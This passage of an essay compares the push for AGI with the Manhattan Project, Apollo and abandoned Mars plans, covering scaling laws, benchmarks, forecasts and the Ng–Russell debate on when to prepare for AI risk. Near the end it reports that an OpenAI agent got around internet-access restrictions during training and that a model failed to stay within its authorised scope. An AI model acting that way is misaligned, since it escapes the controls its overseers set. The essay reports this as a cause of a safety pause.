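Calls for a crash programme in AI were already common in 2019. In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, published that year, the historian of science Joseph Martin and the philosopher Marta Halina begin with the science. When the Manhattan Project started in 1942, physicists had been studying the atom for about half a century and already understood fission, and most of the remaining work was engineering. AI researchers had no comparable understanding of how people or animals learn and reason so flexibly.

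Researchers can now build systems that write software and prove theorems, but they still have no settled theory of intelligence that explains why the systems succeed at one task and fail at another. The lack of a theory makes progress hard to schedule, but it doesn't make the goal impossible, since engineers built steam engines for a century before anyone had a good theory of heat. Even the Manhattan Project had a surprise in 1944, when its scientists found that plutonium from reactors would go off too early in the bomb they had planned, but they understood the problem well enough to switch to another design within months.

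Martin and Halina's second objection is that building the bomb was a clearly defined problem. Its builders had to obtain enough of the right material and bring it together fast enough. After the first test explosion in July 1945, everyone on the project knew they had succeeded. This objection also holds, because researchers still disagree on what would count as AGI.

The war also let the government concentrate talent by putting European refugees and a strong generation of American physicists to work on one goal under military secrecy. Today a few companies employ many of the leading AI researchers, but they compete with one another. The difference has shrunk since 2019 but remains.

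The fourth point, about investment, is out of date. In 2019 no AI project had funding close to the Manhattan Project's, and Martin and Halina thought that only a wealthy state, probably at war, could provide it. In 2026 alone, Meta, which spends the least of the four largest investors, plans to spend about four times the Manhattan Project's total cost. But this spending still isn't part of a single coordinated effort.

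The fifth difference was urgency. Allied scientists feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and Martin and Halina wrote that worries about AI did not reach that scale. American officials now describe AI with an urgency much closer to that of the Allied scientists. The commission wants to race to AGI, and the Genesis order says that the United States is "in a race for global technology dominance". A lack of urgency no longer sets AI apart, whether or not the danger is as great as it seemed in 1942.

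A government can supply money and urgency more easily than anything else, and AI now has a good deal of both. The remaining objections to the Apollo comparison concern the problem itself, and a larger budget would not remove them.

Martin and Halina did find one strong likeness between AI and the atomic bomb project. Nuclear scientists built the bomb but could not control how politicians used it, although a group in Chicago had warned against using it and predicted an arms race. AI researchers may end up in the same position. As a general comparison, Martin and Halina preferred the electrical grid. Private companies built it piece by piece amid arguments over who should run it, and it needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. The comparison fits the spread of AI well, but it is less helpful for thinking about the few companies that train the most capable models, whose work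 looks much more like a large project than the grid did.

### How to tell when a crash programme would work

A problem that is too immature for a crash programme can later become ready for one. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, imagine the United States spending 40% of its GDP on nuclear weapons in 1932. The country would probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew how to divide the problem into pieces. Ten years later the pieces were clear, and different teams could work on them at the same time. They included separating uranium isotopes, working the metals and shaping the explosives that would compress the core.

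John-Clark Levin and Matthijs Maas, then at the universities of Cambridge and Copenhagen, call this property "surface area". A problem with a small surface area needs successive breakthroughs from a few very good thinkers, so extra staff hardly help. As the surface area grows, extra money speeds up progress. Once it is large enough for an Apollo-scale project to succeed within several years, the field has reached what they call the "runway".

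They thought it most likely that AI had not reached a runway by 2020 but would later. Researchers might also have already made the essential discoveries and need only larger models. Or there might never be a runway, because one unexpected idea would turn existing systems into AGI before anyone had time to plan a project.

A roadmap would have to list the problems whose solutions would together produce AGI. It would also need what economists call a production function, an estimate of how much progress a given amount of computing power, data or training time would yield. Levin and Maas add that money is more likely to help if progress depends more on equipment than on rare insights, if researchers have several ways around each obstacle, so that one failure does not stop the whole project, and if they can test ideas quickly.

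The last sign is the behavior of well-informed companies and governments. In 2020 no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year, which Levin and Maas took as evidence that insiders saw no runway. They estimated that an effort on the scale of Apollo or the Manhattan Project would cost about $80 billion a year, which they thought was effectively beyond private companies. Each of the four largest investors plans to spend more than that in 2026.

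By this test, insiders have changed their minds. But the test is weaker than it looked in 2020, because companies also build data centres to serve existing customers and keep up with rivals. Levin and Maas also accept that insiders can be wrong. From 1983 to 1993, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year on a programme aimed at something like AGI, with only a primitive idea of what AGI would require.

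A government that wrongly decides it can reach AGI quickly will still expect others to reach the same conclusion, and may start a race before they do. Levin and Maas worry that international cooperation on AI could look stable for years and then collapse.

### Scaling laws as a roadmap

AI developers do have part of a production function. Scaling laws are formulas that predict how well a model will do in training from its size, the amount of data and the computing power. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this one to more than 400 language models:

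L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training text. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

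DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.94, equivalent to giving each correct token a probability of about 14%. A model ten times as large, trained on ten times the data, would need a hundred times the computing power, and its loss would fall to 1.81, equivalent to a probability of about 16%.

Developers can plan with formulas like this. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. In this respect scaling laws resemble the rocket equation, which engineers could use to predict what a larger rocket would achieve before they built it. But NASA also knew what speed a rocket needed to reach the Moon, whereas nobody knows what loss a model would need to be generally intelligent, or whether any loss would be low enough.

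The loss also does not show which abilities a model will have. Suppose a model has to give a five-digit answer, and its chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 90%. Its chance of getting the whole answer right is the fifth power of that figure, so it rises from 3% to 59%. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford University argued that effects like this explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. But to predict such a jump, a planner would have to know how accuracy on that particular task changes as the loss falls, and there is no general formula for that.

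OpenAI was able to predict from smaller models how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems. It said other abilities remained hard to predict, such as performance on a reasoning test where larger models had been doing worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Formulas like Hoffmann's also leave out much of what developers now do after this first stage of training, such as rewarding a model for correct solutions or letting it work longer on a problem.

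Scaling laws therefore help companies decide how much equipment to buy, but companies cannot use them to list the problems that remain between present systems and AGI. If larger models are enough, companies could succeed without such a list. They would then have been on course for years without being able to show it, and would have reached AGI without the kind of plan that NASA had by the end of 1962.

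### A finishing line for AGI

In September 2026 one AI system came close to a perfect score on a test of general learning, but people still disagreed about what it had achieved. The test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to explore and work out the goal. People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5%.

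The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports two scores that the model received on 3 September. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes information between a model and the games, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the test. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other models, and said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry's claims, disputed that Astra was AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026).

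Kennedy's goal for Apollo was to land a man on the Moon and return him safely, and it did not specify how much the crew should do for themselves. During Apollo 11's descent, controllers on Earth told the crew to ignore alarms from the onboard computer, and nobody thinks the landing counts for less as a result. Calling a system AGI, however, is a claim about what it can do, so it matters how much of a score comes from the model and how much from software its developer built around it. Someone who counts the two as one system has reason to prefer the higher score achieved with that software.

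Choosing between the harnesses would not settle whether Astra is AGI. A perfect score shows that a system can learn unfamiliar games, but the commission's definition requires it to match people in every cognitive domain. A system could pass the test and still be poor at running a long project or judging a legal argument. Developers also tend to raise their systems' scores quickly on any test that becomes famous, so researchers write a harder one.

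A government could avoid the dispute by funding a narrower system. Martin and Halina note that success is usually clear for a system with one task, because developers can compare it with the best human performance. For example, officials could ask for software that finds a certain class of fault in power-station controls, and set a deadline, an error rate and a series of trials. Contractors could then work much as Apollo's did, but the result would not be the general capability that the commission asked Congress to fund.

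## Trees, ladders and the missing Mars landing

AI systems have improved quickly on almost every test that researchers set them. Many people take this as a sign that general intelligence is close, but sceptics dispute this with two comparisons from spaceflight. One likens AI researchers to someone climbing a tree to get to the Moon, who makes steady progress by a method that cannot work. The other starts in 1969. Astronauts had reached the Moon by a method that worked, and planners hoped to put people on Mars in the 1980s, but nobody has gone there yet.

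### Machine translation and the first-step fallacy

In the early 1950s, researchers found that replacing each word of a Russian scientific paper with its dictionary equivalents produced a text that an English-speaking expert could usually understand, with effort. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who organised a conference on machine translation in 1952, shared the early hopes. But in *The Future of Machine Translation* (1962), he sided with a minority who thought the field was stuck and would probably need "a radical change in the whole approach". He gave the phrase "slow neutrons and protons" as an example. A physicist would use background knowledge to tell whether the protons were slow too, but a program could only apply an arbitrary rule.

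Bar-Hillel also explained that the early results had misled people because researchers had solved most of the problems, but only the simplest ones, and the few that remained were very hard. Suppose a project has 100 problems to solve, and each of the last ten takes a hundred times as much work as each of the first ninety. A team that has solved ninety has done only about 8% of the work. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell credits Bar-Hillel with the term "first-step fallacy", which critics use for the belief that any improvement in a program is a step towards general intelligence.

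The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus applied the argument to the whole field of AI in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). Two AI researchers, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by that definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flight to the Moon. Mitchell quotes a later version in which a monkey climbs the tree. Dreyfus credited that version to his brother Stuart, an engineer.

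Dreyfus had evidence of stagnation. In 1956 a chess program at Los Alamos beat a weak player on a reduced, six-by-six board. Nine years later, he wrote, programs still played badly, though now on a full-sized board, and one had lost to a ten-year-old novice. He also noted that in 1959 experts had expected a machine that could read print within about five years, while a flight to the Moon still seemed like science fiction. By 1965 the Moon project was well under way, and a versatile print reader still seemed far off.

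### What a climber can conclude

Someone who climbs 30 metres up a tree when the Moon is overhead gets closer to it by less than a ten-millionth of the distance, but they can't cover the rest by climbing further. Similarly, when a method's limit falls short of the goal, researchers can make steady gains until they reach that limit, and those gains will look just like the early gains of a method that succeeds.

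Steady gains are still some evidence. Suppose a method could run out at any of ten heights, all equally likely, and only the tenth is high enough for the goal. The chance of success starts at one in ten. Once researchers pass the fifth height, half the possibilities are ruled out and the chance doubles to one in five. Gains would be worthless as evidence only if someone already had good reason to think that the goal needs a different method. Everyone has such a reason in the case of trees, but a critic has to give a separate one for AI because the comparison doesn't provide it.

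Dreyfus argued that a good chess player notices an undefended rook without checking every piece, whereas a program has to count through possible moves, whose number grows exponentially. Seymour Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, replied that Dreyfus treated his own inability to imagine an algorithm as evidence that none could work. Papert's complaint was fair about chess, since Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 largely by searching through enormous numbers of positions. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years, which was thirty years too early. But Deep Blue could not play even noughts and crosses, so it was hardly a step towards general intelligence, and this supports the larger point of the tree comparison.

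Machine translation turned out differently. Bar-Hillel was right that dictionaries and grammar rules would not be enough, and in 1995 Elliott Macklovitch still defended him in *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right* (1996). The radical change came from machines that learn from examples, an idea Bar-Hillel had dismissed in 1962 as premature at best. Google moved its translation service to neural networks in 2016. In 2021, Mitchell listed translation between hundreds of languages among the tasks that had proved relatively easy for machines.

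A critic can therefore be right about the limits of a method but wrong about those of the field, because researchers can try another method. Bar-Hillel's critique did not indicate how long that would take, which turned out to be about half a century.

Dreyfus mainly criticized programs that followed explicit rules. He and his brother later contrasted that approach with a rival school that used statistics and drew on neuroscience. In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), he called his book a view of "a bygone period of history". Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, descends from the rival school. We can learn little about deep learning's limits from the chess programs of 1965, so later critics have had to make the case again.

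### Aircraft, rockets and an unknown planet

In *An Analogy For The State Of AI* (2020), the roboticist Rodney Brooks offers a more detailed version of the story about building longer and longer ladders to reach the Moon, using aircraft instead of ladders. In his version, AI research from 1956 onwards corresponds to the balloons, kites and gliders that first got people off the ground, and deep learning corresponds to the first engine light enough for powered flight. Aircraft transformed war, trade and travel, and Brooks expects deep learning to have effects as large. But he places human-level intelligence on the Moon, and getting there takes rockets, which work on different principles.

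This comparison is better than the tree because it allows for a method that is immensely useful but still wrong for the final goal. It also implies that commercial success is weak evidence about AGI, since an airline's profits in 1960 were no indication of whether a Moon landing was possible.

Brooks adds that AI researchers do not know how deep their gravity well is. A low orbit around Earth takes a speed of about 7.9 kilometres a second. The hydrogen engine from the earlier Moon calculation has an exhaust speed of 4.1 kilometres a second, so the rocket equation gives a starting mass of e^(7.9/4.1), or about 7 times the final mass, ignoring air resistance and other losses. For planets of the same density, the speed needed for orbit rises in proportion to diameter. If Earth were twice as wide, the starting mass would therefore be 47 times the final mass. At four times the width, it would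 be more than 2,200 times, and chemical rockets might never reach orbit. Brooks points out that two hundred years ago, nobody knew enough about chemistry and gravity to say whether such rockets could reach the Moon.

The calculation shows how much depends on a quantity that nobody has measured for AI. But this premise doesn't support Brooks's conclusion that human-level intelligence will stay out of reach for "a long, long time", because if researchers cannot tell how deep the well is, it could also be shallow. He admits that he held the belief before he found the analogy.

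Another good objection appears in a reader's comment under his essay. Only empty space lies between an aircraft and the Moon, but there may be many useful systems between current AI and a human mind. Some of these systems could tempt researchers into building longer ladders, while others could turn out to be parts of the rocket.

### Looking for the top of the tree

Diminishing returns, which Dreyfus treated as the warning sign, are an imperfect one. Someone climbing a tree can rise at a steady speed until the last branch, and progress can also slow because the work is getting harder, even when the method is sound. Dreyfus recognised this when he asked whether AI was more like climbing a tree or like approaching the speed of light, where each further gain in speed takes more energy. Still, his argument would be much stronger if gains had been levelling off for several years.

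METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how AI systems' abilities are changing. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the figure is 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. That is a sixtyfold rise in 29 months, or doubling about every five months. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. METR later put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

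METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A correction in March 2026 lowered recent values by up to 20%, only about a third of one doubling. The horizons therefore showed no levelling off through early 2026, but we cannot tell from them whether any has happened since. The Epoch Capabilities Index has not reached a similar measurement limit. Its top score rose from 150 for GPT-5 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch AI puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

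Progress in mathematics has been faster still. In July 2025, Epoch AI released Tier 4, the hardest level of FrontierMath, its set of difficult mathematical problems. The best system at the time solved about 5% of the 50 problems. Fourteen months later GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The test had changed in the meantime, as Epoch AI had corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 to 43. Corrections can raise scores, because a system gets no credit for a right answer if the answer key is wrong. But even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had wrong answer keys, a score of 5% would have meant solving about 9% of the rest, so the corrections would account for little of the rise.

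Levelling off therefore gives little support to the tree comparison at present. Critics have a better case when they ask whether gains on tests carry over to other work. Mitchell describes neural networks that learned shortcuts, statistical patterns that gave correct answers in training but failed in new situations. The rule-based "expert systems" of the 1980s were similarly brittle, because the experts who wrote the rules left out common sense they did not know they were using.

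AI systems have since done well on some of the tests that critics chose. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* expresses doubt that language models can learn a new idea from a few examples, because they struggled with the ARC-AGI puzzles, which require that ability. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the original edition, according to the ARC Prize Foundation. Developers may have trained it on many similar puzzles, so the score does not prove that it learns new ideas as people do. But GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, whose games come without instructions, make it hard to argue that AI systems can handle only what they have seen before.

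*AI is Racing Forward*, an essay from Second Thoughts, objects that researchers tend to evaluate AI on tasks that are easy to evaluate, such as passing the bar exam, and leave out those that are harder to evaluate, such as practising law. Nobody tests whether an AI system can run a classroom of eight-year-olds or sort out a team that is performing badly. A computer can check the results of METR's software tasks, FrontierMath and the ARC-AGI games, so rapid gains on all three could reflect one method that works wherever results are easy to check.

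There is a little direct evidence of this gap. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both main results. Two cases are far too few to show that AI cannot do research, but they do show that competent programming does not guarantee sound research.

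AI systems may also be worse than people at recovering from mistakes. If a system has the same chance of a fatal error in every minute, its chance of finishing a task of length t is e^(−λt), where λ is the rate of such errors. A system with a 50% chance of finishing a 16-hour task would then have an 80% chance of finishing a task of about five hours and a 99% chance of finishing one of about 14 minutes. People can do better than this constant rate, at least until they get tired. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) attributes this partly to metacognition, the ability to monitor and correct one's own work, and suggests that AI agents fail in some surprising ways because they lack it. The paper acknowledges that later models may not fail in the particular example it gives.

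AGI may need something current methods cannot provide. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in September 2026, according to Alliancy. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* goes further, claiming that such models have made no progress on a list of basic problems. One is hierarchical planning, which means breaking a task such as making a sandwich into smaller tasks, down to stepping over the cat on the kitchen floor. That claim is hard to accept when agents complete software projects that would take a person half a day. A critic could answer that the agents do this without real planning, but then no result would count against the claim. Doubters are more persuasive when they name in advance a task that current methods should be unable to do.

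### Mars by 1982

Even Apollo's engineers, who had rockets, did not get people to Mars. Before the Moon landing, NASA engineers Maxime Faget and Paul Purser wrote in *From Mercury to Mars* that they expected experience from Mercury, Gemini, Apollo and a future space station to provide a sound base for flights to other planets. They saw the Moon as a stage on a continuous path to those planets.

Wernher von Braun, who led the development of the Saturn V, had been planning Mars missions since the 1940s. *Humans to Mars*, a NASA history by David Portree, describes an early plan in which the first crew would land a glider on the polar ice cap and then travel 4,000 miles overland to build a runway at the equator. In 1954 von Braun wrote in Collier's magazine that it would be a century or more before people were ready for the journey.

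On 4 August 1969, two weeks after the Moon landing, Wernher von Braun presented NASA's *Manned Mars Landing* (1969) to the Space Task Group, a committee considering what the United States should do next in space. Vice-President Spiro Agnew had given the agency 30 days to prepare it. The plan would have put people on Mars as early as 1982, according to New Space Economy's *Projecting Humanity to Mars*. Von Braun's estimate had fallen from at least a century to 13 years. NASA's head, Thomas Paine, also spoke of the early 1980s. The committee's report that September, *The Post-Apollo Space Program* (1969), called the achievements so far "only a beginning".

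Later planners kept setting dates. Portree examines a selection of 50 Mars studies spanning 50 years. The table lists five dated plans, including one from 1985 in *Bridging the Gap Between Space Station and Mars*.

| Year of plan | Who proposed it | People on Mars by | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Von Braun | 1982 | The government ended work on the nuclear rocket engine he needed in 1973 |
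| 1969 | Space Task Group, faster options | 1980s | President Richard Nixon approved only the Space Shuttle |
| 1985 | John Niehoff, building on a planned space station | early 2020s | The station, due in 1994, received its first long-term crew in 2000 |
| 1989–90 | President George H. W. Bush's Space Exploration Initiative | 2019 | Congress refused most of the money |
| 2016 | Elon Musk, for his company SpaceX | 2025 | SpaceX launched no crew to Mars |

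Musk's nine years was the shortest wait of the five, so half a century of missed dates had not made planners more cautious. The earlier plans missed their dates because politicians declined to pay for them, whereas SpaceX missed its date because it was still developing the rocket it needed. The record is good evidence that people who want to carry out a large project set dates too early, but it does not show that the project is impossible.

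Top travel speed stopped rising at about the same time. In 1961 the engineer G. Harry Stine had extended the trend since 1820 and projected that people would be travelling faster than light by 1982. In May 1969 the crew of Apollo 10 reached 39,897 kilometres an hour. For more than half a century no crew went faster. To reach the speed of light by 1982, travellers would have had to go 27,000 times faster within 13 years, doubling their speed about every 11 months.

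Stine's curve had kept rising because engineers kept changing methods, from horses to trains, aircraft and rockets. People who answer the tree comparison by saying that AI researchers will find a new method are relying on the same kind of history. For travel speed, that run of new methods ended when the next one, nuclear rockets, cost more than anyone would pay. Physics also put an absolute limit on the curve, as physicists in 1961 knew. AI capability has no known limit of that kind, but computing power, electricity and money are all finite.

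### Why nobody went on

Apollo stopped mainly because it had succeeded and the race with the Soviet Union was over. In its report, the Space Task Group asked for a new commitment when the old one had just been fulfilled.

The government was also spending its money elsewhere. NASA's budget had peaked in the mid-1960s, several years before the Moon landing. T. A. Heppenheimer's NASA history *The Space Shuttle Decision* describes how Ralph Abernathy, Martin Luther King's successor as head of the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, led civil rights demonstrators to Cape Canaveral on the eve of the Apollo 11 launch and confronted Paine. They wanted the government to do more for the poor. With the Vietnam War and domestic programmes to pay for, few politicians had reason to push for a Mars mission.

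NASA also couldn't fund its missions from their revenue. Moon rocks had scientific value, but Apollo had no paying customers, and a Mars landing would have had none either. If each landing had earned more than it cost, Congress could hardly have stopped other people from funding the next one.

Of the reasons no one has landed on Mars, lack of revenue applies least to AI, because customers already pay for it. AI developers also have no single goal that would complete their work. But funding could still fall. Scaling laws predict how more computing power would affect a model's performance, but they don't predict demand for it. If investors lost confidence, companies would have to stop increasing the size of their training runs, even if larger ones would work.

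A collapse in funding would probably slow AI rather than end it. Congress could stop Apollo by cutting its funds, but AI has many companies and several governments behind it, and some would carry on with less money. Researchers would also keep the trained models and published methods, whereas NASA's contractors shut down the production line for the Saturn V.

### Smart enough to stop

*A Medium Scenario* (Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez, 2025) compares a possible plateau in AI to the halt in Moon landings after Apollo. Written in response to AI 2027, a well-known scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence, it opens in December 1972, when the last two people to walk on the Moon took off for home. It then describes a future in which AI systems become reliable and can work for long periods, but level off near the ability of a smart person. In the scenario, about 4% of people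 are still cleverer than the best models by spring 2027, and most attempts to automate AI research fail.

The paper claims that progress levels off because greater intelligence takes too much computing power. No similar limit ended Apollo, since NASA could have built more Saturn Vs at a price it already knew. On this point, the two cases share only the pattern of progress levelling off. But the paper also suggests a cause closer to Apollo's. Once a model can do most jobs well, companies that sell AI workers have less reason to pay for a cleverer one, because they would have met their goal, at least commercially.

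They call the future "medium" because the effects are still enormous. By the end of 2029, the American economy in their scenario grows by 20% a year and a quarter of workers are unemployed. The missing Mars landing therefore need not mean that AI will be unimportant, just as air travel changed the world even though aircraft stopped getting faster.

The authors wrote in June 2025, so some of their predictions can already be checked. They expected gains in the ability to solve difficult, novel problems to become slow and expensive by the winter of 2026–27. They made an exception for tasks with answers that a computer can check, where they thought models could easily surpass everyone. GPT-6 Astra's result on FrontierMath falls within that exception. Anthropic's report that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, fits their forecast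 less well. However, people still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind that figure.

Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues also argue that if civilisations usually built superintelligence, some would have spread between the stars and humans would have seen signs of them. Humans have seen no such signs, but this adds little to their case because there are other possible explanations, such as life being very rare. Their scenario is worth taking seriously as one way progress could level off, but it is not evidence that progress will level off.

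### Pauses and forecasts

AI development partly stopped in September 2026 because of how an AI agent behaved, not because money ran out or progress hit a ceiling. During an OpenAI training run, the agent got around restrictions on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and paused other training and tool use for its most capable models, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests.

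A better comparison from spaceflight is the 20-month gap in crewed flights after the Apollo fire. NASA used the time to make the spacecraft safer, and landed on the Moon nine months after flights resumed. OpenAI likewise said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. Google, meanwhile, announced a new frontier model on 30 September. A pause at one company can delay its work, but a lasting halt would need rivals, and probably governments, to stop as well.

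Forecasters disagree about how much time is left, partly because they are forecasting different things. On the prediction site Metaculus, the median forecast in July 2026 was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for a more demanding kind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked about systems that outperform all but the best tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that such AI existed before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. Forecasters with strong track records said 2047.

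Mitchell reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2016 and 2018 gave even odds of human-level AI arriving by a date between 2040 and 2060. The institute's median of 2050 is in the middle of that range, even though AI has advanced enormously since those surveys. This may be a coincidence, because the questions differ. Alternatively, experts may have been too slow to change their minds. The institute has said that the median expert seems to substantially underestimate progress on benchmarks.

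The missed Mars dates are a good reason to discount forecasts from people who are trying to build the thing they are forecasting. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A delay of several years would be ordinary for such an ambitious project, and would not show that the company's approach could not produce one. Stronger evidence would be if AI systems kept improving at mathematics and programming during those years while people still had to choose the research questions and judge the results.

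## Overpopulation on Mars and when to start preparing

If nobody can say when human-level AI will arrive, people have to decide how early to prepare for its dangers. Andrew Ng thought it was too soon to work on the most extreme ones. In *The case against killer robots*, a February 2015 Splinter interview, he said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People might settle Mars in a few hundred years and then die of pollution, he said, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He thought evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away.

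By 2016 Ng had shortened the comparison. Higginbotham reports that after Ng's line in San Francisco about killer robots, Ng said he did not object to committees studying the question, "but I don't want to be on it". In a Quora answer that HuffPost republished, *Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, he applied the comparison to "evil superintelligence" and added, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!"

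### Two claims in one remark

Ng was claiming that the danger is very far off and that nobody can do useful work on it yet. Either claim could be true without the other. Nuclear waste will stay dangerous for thousands of years, yet engineers can design storage for it today. When plague reached Europe in 1347, the danger was immediate, but no physician could have worked on a vaccine because nobody knew that bacteria existed.

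Ng had technical reasons for both claims. At the time, most of deep learning's value came from supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples to match an input, such as a photograph, with an answer, such as a name. Ng told Fortune (2015) that this was a very narrow form of learning and that researchers had not found the right ideas for other kinds. He also told Splinter that translation systems had been trained on nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world but still translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. On this reasoning, human-level AI would need very different algorithms.

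On this view, a safety researcher in 2015 was trying to control a machine whose workings nobody could describe. Ng also thought policymakers were already misallocating resources "to address a phantom" when he expected AI to displace many workers soon. If both claims were true, his conclusion would follow.

But Ng himself undercut the first claim. In another 2015 interview, reposted by the blog Ciencia en Canoa (2015), he said he did not know what would happen in the next five years. Someone that uncertain can hardly be confident that a danger is centuries away. In *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a March 2015 discussion of "unfriendly AI" on the forum LessWrong, a commenter similarly argued that uncertainty is a reason not to assume we have all the time we need. Three years later, OpenAI released its first GPT model, which learned mainly from unlabelled text, a kind of learning for which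 Ng had said the right ideas were still missing.

Others also applied the remark to dangers his reasons did not cover. *AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) quotes a version ending "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out" and contrasts it with an open letter in which 116 technology leaders asked the United Nations to ban lethal autonomous weapons. A weapon that chooses its own targets does not need human-level intelligence, so the limits of supervised learning were no reason to expect such weapons to be far off.

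### Russell's replies

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, answered Ng in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* and in an IEEE Spectrum article based on it, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He argued that the right time to start depends on both when the problem will occur and how long it takes to prepare and implement a solution.

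His example is a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069. The article asks, "would we wait until 2068 to start working on a solution?" The book, as quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Russell's Human Compatible*, asks, "would we say it's too soon to worry?" The book's version is fairer to Ng, who never proposed waiting until the last year. Either way, the example shows that a danger being decades away is not enough reason to put off dealing with it.

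The asteroid comparison is a weaker reply to Ng's second claim. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and engineers know roughly what would deflect it, so work could start at once. In his Overcoming Bias review of the book, Robin Hanson objected that we are very far from knowing even the rough outlines of such distant AI systems. Russell would need to show that some useful work can be done without knowing those details.

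He also called the Mars analogy "a false one", because hardly anyone is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments are spending heavily to make AI more capable. He thought AI research was more like preparing to settle all of humanity on Mars without asking how people would get air, water and food there. In the book he also takes Ng's comparison literally. Mars can't support anyone without equipment, so even one settler would overpopulate it, which is why people planning missions already work on life support.

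Russell's version fits AI better because the people creating the danger are also the ones who could prepare for it. Ng's question remains open, though. Mission planners know what humans breathe, but AI researchers may not know enough about future systems to build the equivalent of an air supply.

### What waiting costs

Suppose preparation takes 15 years and there is a 10% chance that the danger arrives within 15 years. Anyone who waits accepts at least a 10% chance of being unready. Starting today does not remove that chance, since the work would take the full 15 years, but every year of delay adds to it. If the danger is equally likely to arrive in any year, given that it has not arrived already, the chance of being unready is:

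1 − 0.9^((d + p)/15)

Here d is the number of years spent waiting and p is the number of years preparation takes. For a danger with a 1% chance of arriving within 15 years, 0.99 replaces 0.9.

| Preparation takes | 10% chance within 15 years: start now | Wait ten years | 1% chance within 15 years: start now | Wait ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 3.5% | 10% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| 15 years | 10% | 16.1% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
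| 30 years | 19% | 24.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Waiting ten years adds about six percentage points to the total risk when the danger has a 10% chance of arriving within 15 years, and about 0.7 points when the chance is 1%. The length of preparation greatly affects the total risk but hardly changes how much waiting adds to it.

How far off a danger is matters much more when people know roughly when it will come. TIME describes another comparison from Russell's book, in which aliens email humanity to say they will arrive in 30 to 50 years and receive an out-of-office reply. If the message is reliable, preparations that take 15 years could safely start 15 years from now. Ng's "hundreds of years" would justify a much longer wait, but only if he could rule out an earlier arrival.

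People may also not know how long preparation takes, which was Russell's reason for preparing for the asteroid immediately. Suppose preparation could take anywhere from 10 to 60 years, with every length of time equally likely, and the asteroid is 50 years away. Starting immediately gives an 80% chance of finishing in time, and each decade of delay lowers that chance by 20 percentage points.

### When early work is wasted

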